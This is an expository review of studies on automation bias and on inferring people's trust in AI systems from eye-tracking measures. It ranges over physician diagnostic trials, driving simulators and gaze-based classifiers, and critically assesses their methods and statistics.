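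In a trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants. All of them had first completed a course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Reviewers scored the physicians' answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

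According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, the physicians who received some wrong suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received none. The newsletter calls this a 14-point reduction, but the averages differ by 11.6 points, so the larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment. The first group's top-choice diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 percentage points.

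Those averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on these, accuracy on the cases with wrong advice was about 62%, 23 points below the other group's. This is still a smaller drop than the radiologists'. The comparison is rough because physicians in the Pakistani trial could ignore the suggestions entirely and the two studies scored accuracy differently.

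The trial compared physicians who got right advice from AI with physicians who got partly wrong advice, and had no group without AI. It therefore can't show that "AI exposure" caused the loss of accuracy, as AI-Rx claims. Some of the 11.6 points may reflect help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from the wrong suggestions. AI-Rx also concludes that the problem isn't one of education, but all of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it. The protocol's outline of the course also doesn't mention practice with a system that fails, the kind of training that helped the engineering students.

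Neither study tested whether doctors are more careful when a wrong diagnosis would do more harm, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The main results are also based on the doctors' final diagnoses, which don't show why a doctor was wrong. A doctor who never read the laboratory results can give the same wrong answer as one who read them but deferred to ChatGPT, even though the first needs a reason to read the results and the second needs to know how often ChatGPT is wrong.

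## How eye movements are turned into a measure of trust

An eye tracker records where a person looks, so it can show whether a doctor who gave a wrong diagnosis ever looked at the laboratory results. Researchers process this record in several mostly routine steps and then make an inference about trust. That inference depends on which part of the screen the person was looking at and why.

### From a camera to a list of fixations

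Most eye trackers film the eyes under invisible infrared light. Software finds the centre of the pupil and the reflection of the light on the front of the eye, and uses their relative positions to calculate where the eye is pointing. The camera can sit below a screen or in a pair of glasses, which Ebinger and colleagues used in a driving simulator.

Calibration links eye positions to places on the screen. The participant looks at several points in turn, and the software stores the eye position for each. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, used nine points and repeated the procedure until the tracker had captured all nine for both eyes. Their camera then recorded the gaze position 60 times a second. They seated people on chairs without wheels and told them to keep still, but had to drop 5 of their 42 participants because the camera had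 lost track of their eyes in more than half of the trials.

Even a successful calibration leaves some error. For someone sitting 60 cm from a screen, an error of one degree moves the recorded gaze position by about 1 cm. If the kidney result is right next to the proposed dose, a researcher may not be able to tell which one the doctor is looking at.

When people look at a screen, their eyes rest on one place for a fraction of a second (a fixation) and then jump to the next (a saccade). They take in very little during the jumps. Software counts successive gaze positions as a fixation if they stay close together for long enough. Researchers choose the minimum duration. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) used 120 milliseconds, or about seven readings from a camera like Cao and Huang's.

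Finally, the researcher marks the areas of interest and assigns each fixation to one of them.

### A short gaze record

In this invented example, the tracker records the doctor for four seconds after the dosing system proposes a dose of blood thinner. Her screen has four areas of interest: the proposed dose, the system's explanation, the kidney results, and a panel of messages about other patients. The record leaves out saccades to keep the sums simple.

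| Fixation | Area | Length (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposed dose | 400 |
| 2 | Proposed dose | 300 |
| 3 | Explanation | 500 |
| 4 | Kidney results | 100 |
| 5 | Proposed dose | 300 |
| 6 | Kidney results | 700 |
| 7 | Kidney results | 400 |
| 8 | Proposed dose | 500 |
| 9 | Messages | 600 |
| 10 | Proposed dose | 200 |

The dwell share of an area is the time spent looking at it divided by the total looking time. The doctor looked at the kidney results for 1,200 of the 4,000 milliseconds, so the dwell share of those results is 30%.

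| | Proposed dose | Explanation | Kidney results | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell share | 42.5% | 12.5% | 30% | 15% |
| Number of fixations | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Time to first fixation | 0 s | 0.7 s | 1.2 s | 3.2 s |

A transition is a move from one area to another. This record has seven transitions, three of which are between the dose and the kidney results, in either direction.

These figures depend on choices that are easy to overlook. If a fixation must last at least 120 milliseconds, the fourth one no longer counts. The dwell share of the kidney results barely changes, from 30% to 28%, but the doctor's first look at them comes at 1.6 seconds instead of 1.2, and the transitions between the dose and the kidney results fall from three to two. If the researcher instead keeps that fixation but leaves the messages out of the total, the dose's share rises from 42.5% to 50%, although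 the doctor looked at it for the same amount of time. Cao and Huang's measure leaves out time spent on things like the messages, since it counts only the time people spend looking at the AI's suggestion, the task image and their own response.

### What the measures may indicate

Researchers usually read the measures as follows, but each of them also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with trust:

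| Measure | Usual reading | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell share | How much attention an area gets | The size of the area, the amount of text in it and how hard it is to read |
| Number of fixations | How much a person samples an area | The length of the trial, since longer trials contain more fixations |
| Time to first fixation | How high a priority the area has | Its position on the screen, bright colours and reading habits |
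| Transitions | Comparison of two areas | The layout, and memory, since someone who remembers a number needn't look back |
| Pupil diameter | Mental effort | Light, tiredness and emotion |

Studies often combine several eye-movement measures. For example, in *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, Cai, Demir and colleagues recorded how long fixations lasted, how many there were and how soon the first one came.

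Pupil diameter is the least direct measure of trust. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they shrink in bright light, so a white warning panel could hide the widening. Effort can also have many causes. A doctor's pupils could widen over a complicated patient, however much she trusts the dosing system. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, a 2021 study, drivers with low trust had wider pupils in the first stage of the drive than drivers with high trust. The paper attributes this to a higher mental workload, because the low-trust drivers also scanned the driving-related areas more often. Their pupils may therefore have shown how hard they were working, and distrust is only one possible reason for that effort.

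Studies of driving often measure monitoring ratio and monitoring frequency. *Situational Awareness* defines the monitoring ratio as the proportion of time a driver spends looking at the road, which is the road's dwell share. Monitoring frequency is how often the driver switches between the road and everything else. Drivers with the same ratio can have very different frequencies. In one minute, a driver who looks at the road once for six seconds has a monitoring ratio of 10%, and so does one who looks six times for one second each. But the second driver is much more likely to notice a car braking ahead, because the first may go 54 seconds without seeing the road, while the second never goes more than about nine seconds if the glances are evenly spread.

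None of these measures shows whether a person took in what they looked at. In the life-support experiment, some students opened every reading and still couldn't report the contradiction, though they might well have fixated on all the relevant information.

### Less looking, more trust

Kohn and colleagues describe trust as something that nobody can observe directly and that researchers have to infer. Researchers who infer it from gaze usually assume that people check a system because they doubt it, and that checking means looking at the system's work. They therefore treat less looking as a sign of more trust.

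The standard example is a 2016 experiment by Hergeth and colleagues on highly automated driving. Thirty-five people rode in a simulated car that drove itself while they did a visually demanding task unrelated to driving. The researchers measured how often participants looked up to monitor the automation and asked how much they trusted it. Participants who reported more trust tended to monitor less often during the side task. Trust also changed over the session, and as it rose, participants monitored less often.

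The second result is more useful because it concerns changes within people. Some drivers look around more than others, and a comparison between people can't easily separate that habit from distrust. But a driver who gets used to the simulator or bored with the road over time might look up less and give higher trust ratings without the two changes being related.

Hergeth and colleagues concluded that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other behaviour, and that with further refinement it might be possible to infer drivers' trust from it. This is reasonable as a conclusion about a group tendency, but 35 people are too few to estimate its strength precisely. With that sample size, a correlation of −.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.08 to −.65. Even a true correlation of −.4 would leave 84% of the variation in monitoring unexplained, so the number of glances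 would be a poor guide to any one driver's trust.

Inferring trust from gaze depends on the side task, because a person with nothing else to look at will watch the road whether or not they trust the automation. *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020) found that drivers without a side task kept their eyes on the road, while those with one became immersed in it, particularly when they had to write on a phone. The paper interprets this immersion as a sign that they trusted the automation. Yet the drivers reported less trust in the lane keeping as the task became more complicated. Writing a message requires looking at the phone, so their gaze may have shown how much attention the task demanded.

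The same thing happens to the doctor on a full ward. If she looks at the kidney results less because she has other patients' messages to read, she appears to trust the system more, even though the only change is that checking has become harder to fit in.

Lu and Sarter (2019) tested the inference by varying the automation's reliability. Their participants searched for targets in six video feeds from simulated drones, with the help of automation that was either 95% or 50% reliable. As the inference predicts, they looked at the automation more often and for longer when its reliability was low.

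But automation that is wrong half the time also leaves more work for the person. Participants who wanted to find the targets had to look more at the unreliable automation, whether or not they trusted it. The experiment therefore shows that gaze responds to reliability, but trust may not be the reason.

The researchers also primed some participants by giving them information about how reliable the automation was. This is a cleaner test because telling people about errors doesn't create more errors to correct. Lu and Sarter report that the information could affect people's trust and how they searched, including the average length of their saccades. But a change in saccade length suggests a different style of search, which doesn't necessarily involve more checking.

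### When more looking goes with more reliance

Cao and Huang expected the opposite, that people would look more at an AI's suggestion when they relied on it more. They based this partly on older research in which people looked longer at the option they eventually chose.

Participants in the study saw a structure made of 15 coloured cubes and had to work out how it would look from above or below. They answered by colouring squares on a 4-by-4 grid. An AI suggestion appeared on a second grid only after they had clicked on four squares, so that they would start forming their own view first. Each participant did ten puzzles and never learned whether an answer was right. The analysis covers 35 people and 347 trials.

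The researchers correlated the suggestion's dwell share with three other measures. The view from below was the harder task, so they calculated the results separately for each view:

| Correlation of dwell share with | View from above | View from below |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squares matching the suggestion | .19 | .19 |
| Reliance that people reported | .30 | .37 |
| Trust that people reported | .07 | .04 |

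Both rows on reliance are statistically significant, but the row on trust isn't. More looking went with more reliance, whereas Hergeth and colleagues found that more looking went with less trust.

Cao and Huang call the correlations with reliance strong, but a correlation of .19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in how closely people's answers matched the suggestion. The reported *p*-values of about .01 also overstate the certainty of these correlations, because each correlation is based on about 170 trials from only 35 people, and one person's trials tend to resemble each other. If each person had contributed a single trial, a correlation of .19 would have had a *p*-value of about .27, so the correct value lies somewhere between .01 and .27.

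People may also have matched the suggestion without relying on it, since they got 99% of the squares right in the view from above during a practice round without the AI. Cao and Huang have no complete first answers to compare with the final ones, because participants had coloured only part of the grid when the suggestion appeared.

The most telling comparison is between groups that received AI of different quality. The best version got every square right, the middle one 97.5% of them and the worst about 49%:

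| AI quality | Reported trust (1 to 7) | Dwell share, first half of the time after the suggestion appeared | Dwell share, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.19 | 13% | 18% |
| Medium | 4.29 | 12% | 18% |
| Low | 2.30 | 12% | 14% |

Trust fell by almost four points on a seven-point scale, but the overall difference in dwell share, the proportion of time people spent looking at the suggestion, wasn't significant. Anyone who estimated trust from dwell share would have missed nearly all of that fall. The difficulty of the puzzle had a clearer effect on dwell share, which averaged 17% in the view from below and 13% in the view from above.

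Participants' descriptions of their strategies help to explain this. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI, 18 said roughly that they had solved the puzzle first and then compared their answer with the AI's. They were using the suggestion to check their own work, rather than checking the AI. The timing fits, at least for the easier view, where the suggestion's dwell share was 9% at first and rose significantly later. People can evidently get some use out of advice they don't trust. Some who had a poor AI still found its suggestions useful as hints, and one copied the orientation of the pattern but chose the colours without its help.

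Cao and Huang propose instead that looking at the suggestion makes people like it more, so they look at it longer and eventually agree with it. They didn't control where people looked, so their data can't show whether looking led to reliance or the reverse.

### Which area counts as checking

The two findings are compatible. Looking more at the road can go with distrust because the road shows a driver how well the automation is doing, while the AI's grid is the advice itself, and looking at it more goes with using it.

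On the doctor's screen, the advice, the explanation, the evidence and the unrelated messages give four different measures. For each of them, it isn't hard to think of a reason why she might look longer if she trusts the system, and another if she doesn't:

| Area she looks at longer | Possible reason if she trusts the system | Possible reason if she doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed dose | She is copying it into the prescription | It seems too high |
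| Explanation | She accepts it in place of the evidence | She is looking for a flaw in it |
| Kidney results | She is planning the next blood test | She is checking the dose |
| Messages | She thinks the dose needs no more attention | She has rejected the dose and moved on |

Looking at the kidney results is the best candidate for a measure of checking, because those results can show that a dose is wrong. Looking at the explanation is the hardest to interpret, because people may be using it to check the dose or reading it instead of checking.

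*Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a 2019 study, found that the same pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles correlated positively with their gaze at some areas and negatively with their gaze at others. It covered seven areas and three driving styles, while people waited, crossed the road or did a task. In all nine combinations of driving style and activity, more trust was associated with more looking at the crosswalk and the buildings opposite, with correlations of up to .44. The correlations between trust and looking at the approaching vehicles were negative or zero, with the strongest at −.34, and they practically disappeared while people were doing the task.

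Part of such a reversal can occur simply because dwell shares add up to 100%. If trusting pedestrians spend ten percentage points more of their looking time on the crosswalk, they must spend ten points less on the other areas combined. The positive correlation for one area and the negative one for another then reflect the same shift in looking time, so a researcher shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

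Researchers can also disagree, before they collect any data, about whether longer looking indicates more trust or less. In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of 22 people supervising simulated drones in a search for tornado survivors, using the 30 seconds before each trust rating. They predicted that people who trusted the system more would look longer at the important parts of its display. They expected distrustful people to look around the display in a more scattered way, searching for reassurance or alternatives. This agrees with Hergeth and colleagues that distrustful people check more, but differs on where they look.

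Gibbs and colleagues report that gaze was more consistent when trust was high. But judging by their figures, about three-quarters of the ratings counted as low trust. A larger set of gaze records usually contains more variety, so this imbalance may explain part of the difference. A pupil-based index of mental effort did not correlate significantly with trust.

A study can hardly fail to support the theory if either a positive or a negative correlation counts as support. Four areas and five measures give 20 possible correlations with trust. Even if gaze were unrelated to trust and the 20 results were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one correlation being significant at the 5% level. The researcher could then explain its sign using something like the table above.

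Researchers should therefore state before the study which area people must look at for it to count as checking, and why. For the dosing system, they could count fixations on the kidney results from when the dose appears until the doctor accepts or rejects it, because a wrong dose would conflict with those results. They would predict that she looks at the results less when she trusts the system more, so a positive correlation between trust and these fixations would count against their prediction. The cube puzzle would need a different rule because participants had to study the picture of the cubes to solve it. Only a return to the picture after looking at the AI's suggestion could count as checking it, and even then, some participants might have been working out the next square.

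## How reliably gaze measures trust

In 2025, Lee and Gutzwiller reviewed 22 articles on gaze and trust in automation. About half reported that people who trusted the automation more looked significantly less. The rest found no significant relation.

Small samples alone could produce that split. Suppose the true correlation between looking and trust is −.33 in every study, and each study tests 35 people, as Hergeth and colleagues did. Each study would then have about an even chance of a significant result, so around 11 of the 22 would get one. A study would need about 70 people to detect the correlation four times out of five.

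If gaze and trust were unrelated, only about 1 study in 40 would find that people look significantly less when they trust more. Half of the 22 studies found this, which is far more than chance would produce, unless researchers tried many gaze measures and reported only those that gave significant results.

Differences in method probably contribute too. Some questionnaires measure how competent people think a system is, while others measure how wary they are of it, and a driver can think a car is competent but still be wary of it in heavy rain. Researchers also choose different areas of interest. People may look more at the advice when they rely on it and more at the evidence when they doubt it, so the two effects may cancel out if a researcher counts the advice and evidence as one area.

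Gaze is harder to interpret when an AI system's advice and the evidence for it appear in the same place. In a car, the road and the driver's phone are far enough apart for an eye tracker to distinguish a look at one from a look at the other. But when an AI system circles an area on a mammogram, the circle surrounds the tissue a radiologist would examine to check the advice. A radiologist who looks there could be accepting the system's finding or checking it, and the eye tracker records the same fixation either way.

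Counting significant results can't separate these explanations. It would be more informative to pool the correlations and check whether they are stronger in studies that gave the evidence its own area of interest.

### Attention that an eye tracker misses

People can attend to something without looking at it. Psychologists call this covert attention, and an eye tracker doesn't record it. For example, a doctor whose eyes are on the proposed dose may notice a kidney value shown in red next to it.

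In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026), researchers at Paderborn University tested whether an AI system's errors attract covert attention. They use "healthy distrust" to mean caution that makes people alert to possible errors without making them reject the advice outright.

Participants saw two line drawings, one on each side of a central mark. Both drawings flickered, usually at slightly different times, and participants said which had flickered first. People notice an event sooner if they are attending to its location. So if the drawings flicker at the same moment and someone says the left one flickered first 60% of the time, the left drawing has an attentional weight of 0.6.

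The researchers estimated this weight, *w*, together with the person's total processing speed, *A*. If a drawing flickers *t* seconds before the other, the model gives the probability that the person names it as

1 − (1 − *w*)·e^(−*A*·*w*·*t*)

With an *A* of 100 per second and a lead of 20 milliseconds, that is 82% when attention is evenly divided and 88% when the drawing gets 60% of it. Because the differences are small, participants had to make hundreds of these judgements.

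In the main experiment, 51 students first learned to sort the drawings into types A and B. The central mark then showed an "A" or a "B", which was supposedly an AI system's classification of both drawings. It could be right for both, one or neither. After each flicker, participants judged the two classifications. They knew no real AI was involved, and the researchers asked them to imagine one.

When one classification was right and the other wrong, the error attracted no extra attention: the wrongly classified drawing received an average weight of 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.51. Processing speed was 112 per second when both classifications were right and 106 when both were wrong, but the interval for that difference, −2.1 to 14, includes zero. People whose speed fell more were no better at judging the classifications (*r* = .04).

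The difficulty of the drawings did affect attention. In an earlier experiment with 32 students and no AI, a hard-to-sort drawing got a weight of 0.45 beside an easy one, although the researchers had expected hard drawings to get more attention. Colour may be part of the reason, because the easy drawings were blue and stood out slightly more from the grey background than the hard ones, which were red.

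This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to detect distrust from attention, though the task may have hidden an effect. The flicker came almost two seconds after the drawings appeared, when many participants had probably already decided whether the classifications were right. They also had to judge both drawings every time, whereas a doctor can leave a dose unchecked. The researchers asked about trust and distrust six times but left the answers out of their analysis, so the experiment can't show whether attention and trust were related.

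### Looking at the evidence when the advice is wrong

In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 54 participants as each person read 12 claims with supporting evidence and judged whether the claims were true. Four claims came without advice, four with correct AI advice and four with incorrect advice.

| | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
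|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort that people reported (1 to 7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence that people reported (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Right decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Wrong advice raised people's confidence almost as much as right advice did, but their gaze differed more clearly between the two. When the advice was wrong, they made more fixations on the evidence than when it was right, and took longest to move on to the rating panel.

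But the wrong advice misled hardly anyone, since people made at least as many right decisions with it as without any advice. The researchers also asked participants after each piece of advice whether the AI had been correct, which would encourage most people to check. So much of the extra looking probably came from people who had noticed a conflict and were resolving it. Hospitals worry about doctors who don't notice a conflict, and those doctors may have no reason to look longer.

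### From gaze features to a label

A predictive model combines many gaze measures into one estimate. The researcher cuts the recording into segments, often one for each decision, and calculates features such as the number of fixations or the average pupil size. Each segment also needs a label, such as "overtrust" or "high confidence". An algorithm searches for combinations of features that are associated with each label, and the researcher then tests the resulting model on segments the algorithm hasn't used.

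Wang and colleagues used a random forest of 40 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the person spent more than a certain share of the time on saccades, and ends in a label. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, and the forest returns the most common label among the trees.

Similar models can predict different things. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, predicted how much people relied on AI alarms in a monitoring task. Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, reused the data from Cao and Huang's cube puzzles to try to predict people's final answers before they gave them.

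| | What the model predicts | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Undertrust, calibrated trust or overtrust | On a fifth of the data, apparently from the same ten people |
| Wu and colleagues | Appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance | In a second user study |
| Cao and colleagues | How closely the final answer matches the AI's suggestion, and the suggestion's dwell share | On the same people and on new ones |
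| Sun and colleagues | High or low mental effort, high or low confidence, and whether the decision is right | On each person in turn, after training on the others |

Only Wang and colleagues used a label based on trust, and it is shaky. Their participants supervised a simulated map and accepted or rejected alarms from a system that was right between 50% and 90% of the time. Before each session, the researchers told them how reliable the system was. Participants rated their trust after every sixth task, and a mathematical model estimated it for the five tasks between ratings.

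That model keeps two running totals, one for good experiences with the system (*α*) and one for bad (*β*), and estimates trust as *α*/(*α* + *β*). With totals of 8 and 2, trust is 0.80. If a correct alarm adds 0.5 to the first total, trust rises to 0.81. If an error instead adds 1 to the second, trust falls to 0.73. Most of the labels therefore come from a calculation based on the system's record, fitted to the few ratings people gave.

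The researchers then compared trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the percentage of tasks the system got right. They counted trust within 5% of that figure as calibrated, anything higher as overtrust and anything lower as undertrust. But a trust rating isn't a percentage of correct alarms. An average answer of 6 out of 7 becomes 83 if the lowest possible answer counts as 0, and 86 if the researcher divides by 7. If the system is right 80% of the time, 83 counts as calibrated and 86 as overtrust.

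On the test data, the forest correctly identified 88% of the undertrust segments but only 51% of the overtrust segments. It misclassified most of the remaining overtrust segments as calibrated trust. When it classified a segment as overtrust, it was right 84% of the time. In a hospital, missing overtrust is worse than missing undertrust, because a doctor who trusts the system too much can let a wrong dose through.

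Another model estimated the trust score itself in the segments that the forest had classed as calibrated, and it accounted for 90% of the variation. However, one of the model's inputs was the system's reliability, and a calibrated score is by definition within 5% of that reliability. The model could therefore have done well with little information from gaze, although the researchers found that measures of fixations and saccades contributed most.

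The pupil results are also hard to believe. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of .916 between the trust category and how fast the pupil changed size. With three categories, the highest possible value is about .94, so this measure alone should have separated the categories almost perfectly. Yet the forest, which used a different pupil measure and eight other features, missed half of the overtrust. Perhaps the researchers averaged the data before calculating the correlation, which would make it look much stronger than the relation in any single segment.

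Wu and colleagues chose a label closer to what a hospital needs. They object to judging reliance only by whether the final answer is right, because someone who accepts a correct alarm without checking it is right by luck. They describe appropriate reliance as a sensible trade-off between deciding quickly and verifying the AI's suggestion. They report that gaze patterns linked to verification distinguished appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance, and that in the second study the model reliably detected over-reliance and under-reliance while people were working. This is a better test than using a random fifth of one data set, but it provides evidence about reliance and verification rather than trust.

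### Accuracy that comes from guessing the common answer

Sun and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on data from 53 people at a time and tested them on the remaining person. They write that eye tracking carries "robust information about whether a decision is correct", because most of the models predicted whether a decision was correct with about 79% accuracy.

But the participants made the right decision about 79% of the time, so a program that always predicted a right decision, without using any gaze data, would have done just as well.

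A measure called AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right decision than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The seven models' AUCs for distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones were between 0.49 and 0.62.

The trials with incorrect advice matter most here because a wrong decision on them means the person followed the advice. On these trials, the AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, and three of the seven models scored below 0.5. There were only about 39 such decisions, so each score is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way, and the highest may be due to chance.

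The models did better on mental effort and confidence, where the highest AUCs from gaze alone were 0.69 for effort and 0.67 for confidence. The best model classified effort correctly in 66% of trials, but judging by the published scores, labeling every trial "high" would have been correct in about 62%.

Information about the person helped as much as gaze did. Using only a short questionnaire on participants' background, experience with AI and general trust in technology, the best model classified effort correctly in 68% of trials. Combining the questionnaire with gaze data raised one model's accuracy from 64% to 73%, so gaze adds something when used with other information.

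### New people and new tasks

Suppose one doctor in a study reads fast and trusts the AI system, and another reads slowly and doesn't. If the researcher randomly splits their recordings into training and test sets, a model that predicts trust from gaze can do very well by learning to tell the two doctors apart. If a third doctor reads fast but distrusts the system, the model will wrongly predict that she trusts it.

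Random splits make this likely, because segments from the same person end up in both the training data and the test data. In Wang and colleagues' study, neighbouring segments also have nearly the same calculated trust score, so the test partly measures how well the model remembers its training data. Sun and colleagues used a much stricter test, leaving all of one person's data out of training each time.

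Cao and colleagues tested their model on new users, but they had already used everyone's data to choose its features, so information about the test users may have leaked into the model. They report that they could predict how closely the final answer would match the AI's suggestion when people were halfway through the puzzle. Besides gaze, the model used the puzzle's difficulty and how well the squares people had already coloured agreed with the suggestion.

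The researchers also predicted the share of time that people spent looking at the suggestion. Predicting this from gaze is much easier than predicting trust, because the model already has half of the gaze record when it makes its estimate. The features they used had little influence on predictions of how much people said they had relied on the AI, which is the target closest to an attitude.

Cao and colleagues also found that people's agreement with the AI varied more from puzzle to puzzle with the worst version (standard deviation 0.18) than with the best (0.05). The variation in gaze was practically the same for all three versions (*p* = .964), so dwell share did not show that people were treating the advice differently.

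A model that works for new people may still fail on a new task. In Sun and colleagues' study, the claims, the screen and the participants stayed the same, and only the advice changed. Even so, six of the seven models distinguished high from low effort best without AI advice. One model's AUC fell from 0.68 without advice to 0.58 with correct advice. The relation between gaze and effort was weaker when participants had AI advice, which is when an AI designer would want to use it.

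Sun and colleagues recommend giving the model information about the situation. Whether advice is on the screen is easy to record, but they also suggest including whether the advice is correct, which nobody knows in time outside an experiment. If the hospital's software could detect that a dose was wrong, it could correct the dose without needing to track the doctor's gaze.

The participants were also similar to one another. Of the 54, 48 were women, 36 were between 18 and 24, and all had at least some familiarity with AI. Most hospital doctors are older and know far more about their own task than these participants knew about a mix of factual claims.

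### What else moves the eyes

Workload is the most troublesome alternative explanation for gaze patterns because it changes along with trust. Wang and colleagues interpret a lot of time spent on saccades as active monitoring and often as undertrust, but they add that it is also common in complex tasks. If the dosing system performs badly on complicated patients, the doctor will look around more with those patients even if she trusts every dose.

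Researchers sometimes disagree about what a gaze measure means. Wang and colleagues interpret long fixations as a sign of confidence in the system, but Sun and colleagues cite research in which they reflect difficulty and mental effort. Both interpretations may be right for the tasks they came from, which is a good reason not to assume that either applies to a new task.

Expertise creates the opposite problem. An experienced doctor knows where the kidney result is and what a dangerous value looks like, so she may check it in a fifth of a second, while a newly qualified doctor might need a second. A model trained on new doctors' gaze data would probably misclassify the experienced doctor as trusting the system too much.

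Among eye-tracking measures, light mainly affects pupil size. In Sun and colleagues' study, people's pupils were larger when they read the evidence without AI advice, which fits the greater effort they reported. But the screen may also have been darker without the advice panel, which would enlarge pupils too. Researchers can fairly easily control for this by replacing the advice panel with a neutral one of the same brightness.

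The other confounds take more work to control. Comparing each person with their own earlier recordings removes the effect of stable habits such as reading speed, and giving everyone the same cases keeps difficulty constant. Workload is harder to hold constant because distrust adds to it. A doctor who doubts a dose, for example, has to check it. It would make more sense to measure workload separately and test whether gaze still predicts trust among people with the same workload.

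Covert attention (noticing something without looking directly at it) limits what eye tracking can show. If the eye tracker records that the doctor never looked at the kidney result, she may still have seen its red colour from the corner of her eye. People can notice a colour or a flashing warning this way, but they can hardly read small digits. If a doctor never fixates on a number, a hospital can therefore be somewhat confident that she didn't read it, as long as the number wasn't also available elsewhere, such as in her memory.

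### Using gaze to prompt a check

Researchers are developing displays that respond to gaze. Wu and colleagues suggest that their model could trigger messages when someone relies too much or too little on the AI. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) assessed decision support linked to an eye tracker in a simulated drone task. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) combines simulated gaze with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to personalise what a display highlights.

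A prompt can fail by appearing when the person has already checked the advice, or by not appearing when they haven't. Sun and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often each would happen if a model used only gaze data. Their best AUC for trials with wrong advice was 0.61. If the model's scores for right and wrong decisions form two bell curves of equal width, and the designer accepts prompts on a fifth of the right decisions, the model would flag about a third of the wrong ones. Out of 100 decisions with wrong advice, 18 were wrong. The model would prompt in 6 of those and miss 12, and it would also interrupt 16 decisions where the person was about to answer correctly.

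Most AI advice is right, which makes the task harder still. Suppose the doctor writes 1,000 prescriptions for blood thinners and the system gets 2% of the doses wrong. She accepts 100 of the doses without looking at the kidney results, and 2 of those are wrong. A fairly good detector recognises 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 doses that she did check. The simplest alternative is a prompt with every prescription, which needs no eye tracker:

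| In 1,000 prescriptions | Prompt triggered by gaze | Prompt every time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on unchecked doses | 80 | 100 |
| Prompts on doses she had already checked | 90 | 900 |
| Unchecked wrong doses with a prompt | 1.6 | 2 |
| Unchecked wrong doses without a prompt | 0.4 | 0 |

Even when the detector is right that the doctor hasn't checked a dose, its prompt nearly always interrupts her over a dose that is correct. Gaze can show that she hasn't checked, but it can't show whether the dose is wrong until she looks at the evidence.

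The value of the prompts depends on how much the interruptions burden her. If she responds to each one with the careful recalculation described earlier, she loses 1 unit per check, catches 80% of errors and overturns 1 correct dose in 200. With a loss of 1,000 units for a wrong dose of blood thinner, each check she would otherwise have skipped gains about 10 units. The gaze prompts gain 808 units in total and the constant prompts 1,010, before subtracting the burden of needless prompts. The gaze prompts are better overall if each needless prompt loses her more than a quarter of a unit.

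This assumes that she obeys every prompt. If the constant prompts led her to ignore more than one in five of them, they would help less than the gaze prompts, even if needless prompts had no downside.

A safer design would check whether the doctor is about to accept a dose without having looked at the kidney results, instead of estimating how much she trusts the system. This check is easy to explain to her, and she can see immediately when it is wrong. If the results open only when she clicks on them, the software can do this check without an eye tracker.

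A prompt for unopened readings would still miss people who look at a reading without taking it in. In the second life-support experiment, it could have helped 6 of the 11 students misled by the wrong diagnosis, but it would never have appeared for the other 5, who had opened the readings. Prompts might also create more such cases, because a doctor who learns that a quick glance at the kidney results prevents the prompt may start glancing at them just to avoid it.

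Eye trackers will sometimes fail. Wang and colleagues recruited 12 people but lost the data from 2 to interruptions and equipment faults, and Sun and colleagues excluded trials with too little usable gaze data. A ward can't exclude a patient because the camera failed to track the doctor's eyes. The software would have to treat missing gaze data either as a failure to check, which adds needless prompts, or as a completed check, which could let a wrong dose through without a prompt.

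A hospital could first run the detector silently, recording when it would have prompted doctors, and compare those moments with the wrong doses that doctors accepted. At the rates in the example, the hospital would need about 10,000 prescriptions to collect 20 unchecked wrong doses. Practice sessions with planted errors would be much faster, but doctors who know they are practicing may look at the evidence more than they do on the ward.

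## What gaze shows when the cost of error changes

Hardly anyone has raised the cost of an error while recording where people look. Judging by its title, the closest study is *Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025), from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Thirty-five people took part in an AI-assisted experiment on how the consequences of an error affect trust. Its public listing stops before the results, so it can't be used as evidence here.

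The other evidence comes from simulations of driving, flying and intensive care. Only the flying experiment raised the stakes without also changing how good the automation seemed.

### A drive in the rain

Ebinger and colleagues put 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway, with the driver as a fallback. Each drive lasted about 15 minutes. Drivers could watch YouTube videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how they divided their gaze between the tablet and the driving. The researchers asked them eight times per drive how much they trusted the system at that moment.

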